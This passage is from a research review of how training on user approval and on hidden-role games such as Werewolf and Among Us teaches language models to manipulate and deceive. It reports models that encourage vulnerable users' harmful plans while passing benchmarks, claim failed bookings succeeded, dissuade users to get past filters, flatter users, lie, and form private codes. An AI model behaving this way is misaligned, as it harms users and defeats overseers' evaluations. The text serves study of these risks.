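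The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had been through safety training and rarely behaved badly except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction considers selling medication from work to pay for tickets. The trained model calls the plan clever and suggests how to hide it. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

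Some of the set-ups are artificial, as the researchers acknowledge. The booking tool consistently fails, and users in the advice conversations who take the risk have a good experience and then rate the chatbot more highly. The experiments show what a model can learn from flawed approval, but they don't measure how often real approval is flawed in this way.

### How 2% of users were enough

At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy users more realistic. Notes in the chatbot's memory described most of them as independent, and these users rewarded sound advice. The notes described the rest as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and those users rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while advising everyone else properly.

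To see why this pays, suppose independent users rate sound advice 8 and encouragement 2, while vulnerable users rate them 3 and 9.

| What the model does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 7.90 |
| Encourages everyone | 2.14 |
| Encourages only vulnerable users | 8.02 |

Treating the two groups differently scores highest. It raises the average by only 0.12 points, which a developer could easily overlook, but the training signal can be much stronger. According to the paper, the algorithm gives a thumbs-down to the lowest-rated 6.25% of all conversations. If the 2% of users who are vulnerable all dislike sound advice, their conversations could make up about a third of that 6.25%. The model would then get many corrections for giving these users good advice.

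In another test, half of the users were vulnerable, but the notes didn't mention gullibility, and the only clue was each user's favourite colour. The model learned to encourage people who liked red and advise people who liked blue, and it learned this faster than with the original notes. Williams and colleagues suspect that describing someone as gullible makes a safety-trained model more careful at first. When the opening situations contained no clue, the model had to work out who was vulnerable during the conversation and often guessed wrong. It behaved harmfully with 75% of vulnerable users and 20% of the others.

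In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, the model became more likely to take anyone's side when users hid their wish for validation. A model that can tell its users apart can confine the harm to a few, which makes the harm harder to find. If the model behaves badly with 2% of users, someone who reads 100 random transcripts will see two cases on average and has a 13% chance of seeing none.

Standard benchmarks may miss the manipulation because they may not contain the cue that triggers it. Williams and colleagues ran two tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and one for toxic language, and the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as before training. They compare the manipulation to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular cue triggers, although nobody planted it in this case.

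The researchers also looked for signs of intent by asking a trained model to reason before replying, which it had not done in training. One user was a restaurant owner struggling to stay off methamphetamine. The model wrote that it needed to validate his beliefs to keep him coming back, then told him to take a small dose. More often, it wrote that the harmful advice was for the user's own good. Such reasoning resembles a plan to manipulate, but the model may have been justifying a reply that training had already made likely. The researchers call it motivated reasoning and draw no firm conclusion about intent.

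### What safety data and filters changed

One attempted remedy was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training, but harmful behaviour fell only a little, even when these made up 75% of the data. The model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests did improve, which made it look safer than it was. The safety examples probably differed enough from the therapy conversations for the model to learn safe behaviour from them while still learning harmful behaviour in therapy.

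The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before each round of training. The researchers tried filtering with a general question about harm, a list of principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. The filters often helped, but none was clearly the best.

In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had gone through, but the model learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. As with the judges in earlier sections, blocking one exploit led to another. The failure was visible to GPT-4o-mini, and its instructions gave hiding such an error as an example of deception, but it still let many of these conversations through. In the therapy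 conversations, GPT-4o-mini removed most of the openly harmful ones, but the model still became harmful from training on the borderline cases that remained.

These results come from small models from 2024 trained with a simple method, so they provide little evidence about how readily a current model would learn the same behaviour.

### Winning buyers, voters and followers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over an audience. A model wrote two versions of a sales pitch, campaign statement or social media post, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model with supervised fine-tuning on the version most of the audience preferred. In a second variant, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of both versions.

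The table shows results for the second variant. The win rate compares the trained model with its untrained version, so 50% means no improvement. The other columns show the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged before and after training.

| Market and model | Win rate | False or misleading content | Other flagged content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen3-8B | 50.5% | 0.9 → 1.3 | – |
| Sales, Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 2.3 → 2.6 | – |
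| Elections, Qwen3-8B | 53.0% | 5.7 → 7.2 | Populism: 26.7 → 29.9 |
| Elections, Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 5.1 → 6.4 | Populism: 23.0 → 25.0 |
| Social media, Qwen3-8B | 57.5% | 1.7 → 4.8 | Unsafe encouragement: 1.6 → 1.9 |
| Social media, Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 7.8 → 5.5 | Unsafe encouragement: 1.0 → 1.4 |

Harmful content increased in most cases, even though the models were instructed to stick to the facts. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material. Another gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78.

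The abstract makes the effect sound larger and tidier than it is. It reports a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, which is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. It also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the training variant with the 6.3-point gain raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%, and the 14.0% rise came from a different variant. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

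False claims also can't explain most of the gain in sales. For Llama, misleading pitches became 0.3 percentage points more common, while the win rate rose by 5.9 points. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, this would account for only 0.3 of the 5.9 points, unless GPT-4o missed most of the misleading pitches. The model probably improved mainly by writing more appealing text, and it also became slightly less accurate.

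Populism and misleading sales claims increased again with a second simulated audience, which was described only by age, income and similar traits. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

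According to OpenAI's longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but the company believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company said they had "likely" amplified the problem.

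This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment that removed the ratings and left everything else the same. The episode therefore supports the idea that training on approval produces flattery, but it doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

The update also shows how such a model can get through testing. OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. User approval is unlikely to reveal sycophancy in a model trained on user approval. OpenAI later promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even if trial users liked the model.

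### Are real people as easy to manipulate?

One objection to the 2024 experiment is that a language model told to play a gullible patient will reward terrible advice more reliably than any real patient would. Williams and colleagues reply that only a small minority of real users would have to behave this way. They also cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and others, in which models trained on people's ratings learned to convince the raters that wrong answers were right. Those models knew nothing about the individual raters, whereas a chatbot with memory can adapt to each user.

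The reply is only partly convincing, because real feedback is also much scarcer than in the simulation. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a "love" reaction. At that rate, a million messages would bring about 1,000 such reactions, of which perhaps 20 would come from a vulnerable 2% of users. A large company still collects enough data for a pattern to emerge, but the signal would be weaker and noisier than in the experiment.

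Han and colleagues provide the most direct evidence from real users. They trained a reward model to predict whether users would give a response a heart, then used it alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety to train a language model. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version with the strongest heart reward received 28% more hearts than the version without one. It also said goodbye more often, and the share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. Such messages had been twice as likely as others to get a heart. In some conversations, the model said goodbye on every turn, even though the user kept writing.

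Approval from real people can also teach a model manipulative habits such as needless goodbyes, though these are much less serious than encouraging an addiction. Heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where people may be more open to influence. The paper reports that helpfulness was maintained, but the strongest version's helpfulness score fell by 16%.

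A reward model can score a new version of a chatbot higher even when users engage with it less deeply. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of Meta's social chatbots. A reward model based on user conversations scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, a higher rate than for any successful version, but its users engaged 2.9% less deeply. The team found reactions such as thumbs-up too noisy to be the main reward, and used predictions of them only to select examples for fine-tuning.

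El and Zou tested their Llama sales model on people, who preferred its product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 choices (56%). This is close to the result with simulated buyers. Only 38 participants made these choices, so they are weaker evidence than 925 independent choices would be. They also don't show whether participants noticed or minded the false claims.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of more serious harm, based on an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance because of abuse or a mental health crisis. Fewer than one in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, such as when Claude confirmed someone's belief that an organised group was stalking them.

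In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with at least moderate potential for such distortion received more thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which Claude made moral judgements or personal decisions for the user. A developer who rewarded thumbs-up would therefore, on average, be rewarding these conversations, though the study can't show that users liked them because of the distortion or that training on ratings caused it.

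Controlled experiments could show whether a model changes what people think and do. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses such experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. It separately measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether they work. Running the same experiment on a model before and after training on user approval would test the main claim of Williams and colleagues without exposing anyone to advice about drugs.

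Asking for ratings later, when users know how things turned out, would help in some cases but might not in others. A traveller who had discovered that a booking was fake would no longer give it a thumbs-up. Sharma and colleagues found that people who had sent messages written by Claude and regretted it gave fewer thumbs-up than average. But people who had come to believe something false with Claude's help gave more, and most of them still believed it, so waiting might not change their ratings.

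## Training in hidden-role games

In a hidden-role game such as Werewolf or Among Us, a few players secretly work against the rest, and everyone discusses and votes on whom to eliminate. The rules determine the winner, so the reward doesn't depend on a judge's opinion or a user's rating. To win, the majority has to work out who is lying, and the hidden players have to lie convincingly. A model that learns to deceive in such a game might also deceive in other settings.

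### A small game and one accusation

In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2025) built a simplified text version of Among Us. Four crewmates and one impostor move around a small grid of rooms. The crewmates have tasks to do and see nothing while doing them. The impostor can kill a crewmate in the same room, but must then wait before killing again. Anyone who finds a body can report it, which starts a discussion. Each living player speaks twice, then all of them vote, and the player with the most votes is removed from the game. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or voting out the impostor. The impostor wins when only one crewmate is left.

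Suppose Yellow reports Purple's body. Blue, a crewmate who saw nothing, thinks Red, Green and Yellow are equally likely to be the impostor. Then Green says, "I saw Red leaving that room." How much this should change Blue's mind depends on how likely Green would be to say it in each case.

| Impostor | Blue's belief before | Chance that Green says this | Blue's belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33% | 30% | 60% |
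| Green | 33% | 15% | 30% |
| Yellow | 33% | 5% | 10% |

If Red is the impostor, Green can report it only if Green was close enough to see. If Green is the impostor, Green needs someone to blame. If Yellow is the impostor, Red may just have been passing through. The last column is each belief multiplied by the chance in the third column, with the results scaled to add up to 100%.

If impostors in this group were quicker to accuse, so that a guilty Green would say this 60% of the time, Blue's suspicion of Green would rise to 63% and suspicion of Red would fall slightly, to 32%. The same accusation can therefore be evidence against the accused in one group and against the accuser in another. Players have to learn how to interpret accusations from their opponents' behavior, and what they learn may not hold for other opponents.

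### Rewards for listening and speaking

Sarkar and colleagues trained RWKV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that can process very long game records efficiently. They first tried standard reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, plus small rewards for finished tasks. The model won more often but remained bad at identifying the impostor.

The final result of a game is weak evidence of whether any one message or vote was good. A crewmate can vote for the impostor and still lose because the others vote for someone else, or vote for an innocent player and still win. Even a model that had learned to spot impostors soon lost this ability when it was trained only to win, and began voting for every player with equal probability.

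The researchers therefore added two training signals. Before the discussion and after every message, the game asks each living crewmate whom they would vote for and records the probabilities. These answers don't affect the game. The listening objective trains the model to give the true impostor a high probability:

$$L_{\text{listen}} = -\log \pi(q \mid \tau_t^i)$$

Here q is a vote for the true impostor, τ is everything crewmate i has seen and heard up to time t, and π is the probability the model gives to that vote. If Red is the impostor, Green's accusation lowers Blue's loss from 1.10 to 0.51. This is supervised learning, since the game supplies the right answer, and it gives the model feedback after every message instead of once per game.

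There is no stored answer for what a player should say, so speaking needs a reward. A message earns the change it causes in the living crewmates' combined belief in the true impostor:

$$B_t = \sum_{k \in C_t} \pi^k(q \mid \tau_t^k), \qquad r_t = B_t - B_{t'}$$

C_t is the set of living crewmates, and t′ is the time of the previous survey. Suppose Green really saw Red and is 90% sure that Red is the impostor. Blue and Yellow raise their own estimates from 33% to 60%, so the sum rises from 1.57 to 2.10 and Green earns 0.53. If Yellow were the impostor, Blue's belief in the true impostor would fall from 33% to 10%, which would reduce Green's reward.

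Unlike Sotopia-RL, this assigns credit to single messages without asking a judge how important they were. It works only because the program has access to the game's hidden fact. Impostors are trained with the sign reversed, so they earn a reward for moving beliefs away from the truth. Abdulhai and colleagues penalized their house seller for the same effect.

### What the crewmates learned

Crewmates trained with both signals won twice as often as those trained with standard reinforcement learning, and more than three times as often as an untrained RWKV model with 7 billion parameters. The untrained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters each won less than 20% of their games.

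Most of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning came from the listening objective. Training on that objective alone raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy at naming the impostor from 20% to 62%. Model size made little difference, with accuracy of 60% at 169 million parameters and 65% at 7 billion. Adding the speaking reward to reinforcement learning with listening brought a relatively small gain. That gain may not come from the speaking reward, because the researchers also gave the listening objective thirty times as much weight in that version to keep training stable.

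The untrained model's messages were unfocused and often included an invented wider story around the game. The trained crewmates named suspects and gave reasons, for example that Green was leaving the room where the body lay. They also made up evidence. In one game, Yellow found Purple's body, and Green later announced that Red had killed Blue. Blue, who was still alive, spoke next and agreed that Red was the impostor. The group correctly voted Red out.

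The speaking reward encourages this because it depends on whether the others suspect the right player, not on whether the evidence is true. The side with nothing to hide can therefore learn to lie as well. Training could penalize false statements here too, since the game records where everyone was.

Sarkar and colleagues then trained impostors and crewmates in turn, each against earlier versions of the other. The impostors learned to talk like crewmates and to accuse whoever accused them. After a few rounds, the crewmates' win rate against these impostors settled between 51% and 56%, so their strategy didn't depend on facing a naive opponent.

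Training all the crewmates together sometimes produced private codes. In one, the crewmates stayed silent during discussions and voted for the only player who spoke, the impostor. In another, they all waited in the starting room and voted out anyone who left. These tricks won almost every game against the first impostor, but they would fail against an impostor who knew the code or with a teammate who didn't. The researchers prevented them by keeping one crewmate fixed at the listening-only version, which couldn't learn the code. They also penalized drift from the original model, because without a strong enough penalty the discussions turned into random tokens after a few rounds.

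### Earlier agents

Agents were trained to play hidden-role games before they could use language. In *Hidden Agenda*, Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2022) trained agents in a game where crewmates collect fuel for a spaceship while an impostor tries to freeze them. The agents could communicate only by voting. During each 25-step vote, they could see the others' latest choices and change their own. An additional objective trained them to predict each player's role, much like the later listening objective. The network that estimated future reward also received the true roles during training. With these two additions, the crewmates came to dominate in five of ten runs, three times mainly by voting and twice by finishing their tasks. Without the additions, the impostor dominated in all ten runs.

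Later systems used a language model to talk and trained a separate, smaller network to make decisions. In *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), the language model proposed several moves and the network chose one. In Werewolf, the werewolves secretly kill a player each night, and everyone discusses and votes during the day. Among the villagers, the Seer can check one player's role each night, and the Doctor can protect one player.

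On the first night, the Doctor doesn't know whom to trust, so their best move is to protect themselves. The language model alone protected someone else 38% of the time, while the trained network protected itself 94% of the time. In games with six people, the full agent won 52% of the time, the same as a person in that seat, while the language model alone won 42%. Each role's figure comes from 100 games, so these differences are suggestive but not conclusive.

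*Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf* (2024) describes a similar division of labour between a decision module and a language model. The module was trained on 18,800 human games and with reinforcement learning, and its output determines what the language model says. The method in *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (2025) groups possible remarks into a limited number of strategies, so that techniques from game theory can choose among them.

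### Can winning alone be enough?

Two papers from autumn 2026 disagree about this. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) rewarded one player for winning in each of six games and found no reliable improvement. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 and ended at 0.38.

Rewards for narrower skills worked better. Rewarding a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for naming the werewolves correctly raised its accuracy from 46% to 65%. The scores below show its accuracy by game day. They combine the share of werewolves the model found with the share of its accusations that were right, on a scale from 0 to 1.

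| Day of the game | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

Before training, the model's beliefs got worse as the game went on, although there was more evidence. After training, they got better.

Zhang and colleagues also rewarded models for influencing other players. In Avalon, players vote on who should go on a mission. The other players voted once without the trained player's message and once after reading it, and the reward depended on the second result and how much it differed from the first. Across five models, votes went the intended way 11 to 21 percentage points more often after training. Persuading voters in One Night Werewolf was harder to learn, with gains of 2 to 29 points.

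In Avalon, the model playing the Assassin did learn when rewarded only for winning. The Assassin can win an otherwise lost game by guessing which opponent is Merlin, so the result depends largely on that one guess. The trained model said very little during the game and got better at identifying Merlin. This supports the explanation that winning is a weak training signal when it depends on many players' decisions.

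He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on three hidden-role games, with a reward based only on the game's result and a penalty for malformed moves. The table shows the trained model's win rate against the larger Gemma-3-27B in those games and in three others it had not trained on.

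| Training | Trained games | New games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3 | 38.6 |
| Imitation of stronger models' winning games | 56.7 | 39.7 |
| Then 180 steps of reinforcement learning | 81.1 | 54.4 |
| Then 240 steps of reinforcement learning | 85.6 | 44.7 |

The model already played decently after imitation training, so it made good moves that reinforcement learning could reinforce. He and colleagues also formed each GRPO group from eight games with the same roles and seats, which removes the luck of being dealt an easy role. It is unclear which of these differences from the other study mattered most.

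The gain on new games is less certain than the gain on the trained ones. The researchers chose the 180-step version because it did best on the new games, so 54.4% is a somewhat optimistic estimate. A repeat of the run reached 51.4% after 60 steps but fell to 38.1% after 180. Ten shorter runs averaged 45.8%, above the 39.7% from imitation alone. Too much training made the model worse at roles it had not practised. In the game Resistance, spies who should sabotage missions did so 98% of the time after 180 steps but only 60% after 240.

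### One model in every seat

In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) have a single model play everyone in the conversation. Spreading one final reward over thousands of tokens is very noisy, so their method, OMAR, computes PPO's advantages in two stages. It first treats each turn as one step and computes the turn's advantage. It then uses that advantage as the reward at the end of the turn to compute each token's advantage.

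In Werewolf, each player on the winning side earns a reward of 1 and each loser earns 0, with a 25% deduction for players eliminated early. After training, the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. The reported rate of effective identity concealment was 59% among surviving werewolves and 35% among eliminated ones. Both groups come from the trained model, so this difference doesn't show that training taught concealment. Surviving werewolves also have more turns in which to conceal their identity.

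A particular weakness of self-play in hidden-role games is that one team always wins, so half the players may earn a reward even if everyone talks nonsense. The models repeated the game's instructions and mixed languages. To prevent this, Jiang and colleagues started from human games, stopped training early, and had GPT-5 check every remark, so training needed a judge even though the final result did not. A remark that failed the check earned no reward. Without these measures, training collapsed.

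He and colleagues ran into a similar problem. Their self-play model improved as fast as the others at first, then broke down near step 90, producing text until it hit the length limit. Training one player with fixed teammates against a fixed opponent was more stable. It also did better on new games than training a whole team at once, which reached only about 47%.

Shared weights also make Zhang and colleagues' Werewolf result hard to interpret. They trained all players on one side of a six-player game, rewarding them for identifying roles and coordinating votes, and that side's win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100%. The players may have become very good at reading their opponents, but they may also have learned to recognize each other's phrasing, as Sarkar and colleagues' silent crewmates did, or to exploit opponents that never adapted. Replacing one teammate with an unfamiliar model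 would help distinguish these explanations.

### Evasive impostors and persistent guides

Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, provide a baseline for judging what training adds. They ran 1,100 games of Among Us with Llama 3.2 agents that had no training in the game. Of the remarks classed as deceptive, 91.2% were equivocation, such as "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened," and only 2.2% were outright falsehoods. No type of deception predicted winning.

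A language model assigned these labels, and two people who labelled 50 remarks agreed only 73% of the time, so vague remarks are hard to tell from deceptive ones. The researchers also found more equivocation in games with more ejections, which they interpret as a response to social pressure. But games with more ejections also have more meetings, and so more remarks of every kind.

Counting remarks doesn't measure deception through action. In Sarkar and colleagues' game, an impostor waiting in a room looks exactly like a crewmate working there. *Lies We Can See* (2026) moves Among Us into Minecraft's three-dimensional world to measure deception in both speech and action.

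*CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) simulates New York with agents whose identities are hidden. In the simulation, 150 Blue agents try to reach their destinations, while 100 Red agents pose as helpful guides and steer them past advertising billboards. Over ten rounds of training with KTO, the method used in the thumbs-up experiment, the share of Blue agents that arrived rose from 46.0% to 57.3%. But even in the best round for safety, 70.7% passed a billboard.

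Blue agents rejected more than 90% of suggestions to go straight to a billboard. Repeated suggestions worked better, and 84.6% of the agents that turned down a first malicious suggestion still ended up at a billboard. Some may have done so without any persuasion, since the measure counts every visit, and agents on longer journeys meet more Red agents and pass more places. Comparison with a run without Red agents would show how many visits persuasion caused. Still, the result suggests that a single message is not enough to test resistance to manipulation.

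### Does the skill leave the game?

He and colleagues tested their Qwen3-4B model against Qwen3.8-27B, an opponent it had not played against before. The table gives the 4B model's win rates, in percent, over all six games.

| Side and opponent | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, against the training opponent | 44.4 | 61.1 |
| Majority, against a new opponent | 40.8 | 57.2 |
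| Hidden side, against the training opponent | 51.9 | 74.4 |
| Hidden side, against a new opponent | 37.5 | 37.5 |

The majority's skill carried over completely, but the hidden side's gain disappeared. The majority had learned to share information and vote together, which helps against any opponent. A lie works only if the listener believes it, and the model had practised on only one listener. Training against several opponents might teach the model to deceive more generally, which would improve its play but also make it more worrying. Xu and colleagues' agent did somewhat better after training with a varied population than after self-play, winning 30% instead of 26% as a villager and 70% instead of 66% as a werewolf.

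Evidence for transfer to other social tasks is thinner. He and colleagues entered models of three sizes in a tournament of 17 competitive games. Reinforcement learning raised their ratings by 39 to 80 points on the Elo scale used in chess. The 4B model gained 42 points, which means it would win about 56% of games against the version without this training. Performance improved in hidden-role games and, for two of the three sizes, in bargaining games, but didn't change significantly in bluffing games or other kinds. OMAR's good results in Sotopia aren't evidence of transfer, because Jiang and colleagues trained a separate model on Sotopia itself.

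Some habits the models learned would be unwelcome in ordinary conversation. The players in He et al. began to copy each other's remarks to line up votes or blend in. At the peak, about half of their speeches were near-copies of earlier ones, and a judge's ratings of their believability fell.

Anyone who wants to use such training most needs to know whether practice at lying affects honesty elsewhere. During the games, the hidden players told fewer outright lies (from 13% of speeches to 8%) but more often cast suspicion on someone they knew to be innocent (from 22% to 34%). An accusation is safer than a false alibi because other players can't use the game record to disprove it.

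He and colleagues then ran the model on AI-LieDar, a test in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news from a user. Outright falsehoods fell from 47% of dialogues after imitation training to 31% after 240 steps of reinforcement learning, while partial lies, such as evasion and concealment, rose from 27% to 45%. The total barely changed, from 74% to 76%, but the deception became harder to catch. The model had practised both sides of the games, so we can't tell whether the lying roles caused the shift. Training a copy that plays only on the majority side would show whether they did.

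Counting lies can also miss a change in how often they succeed. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes models that play customer service agents with a reason to mislead customers. Supervised fine-tuning on dialogues graded for deception made their lies succeed more often, without a clear change in how often they lied. A test of game-trained models should therefore also measure how often the listener comes to believe something false.
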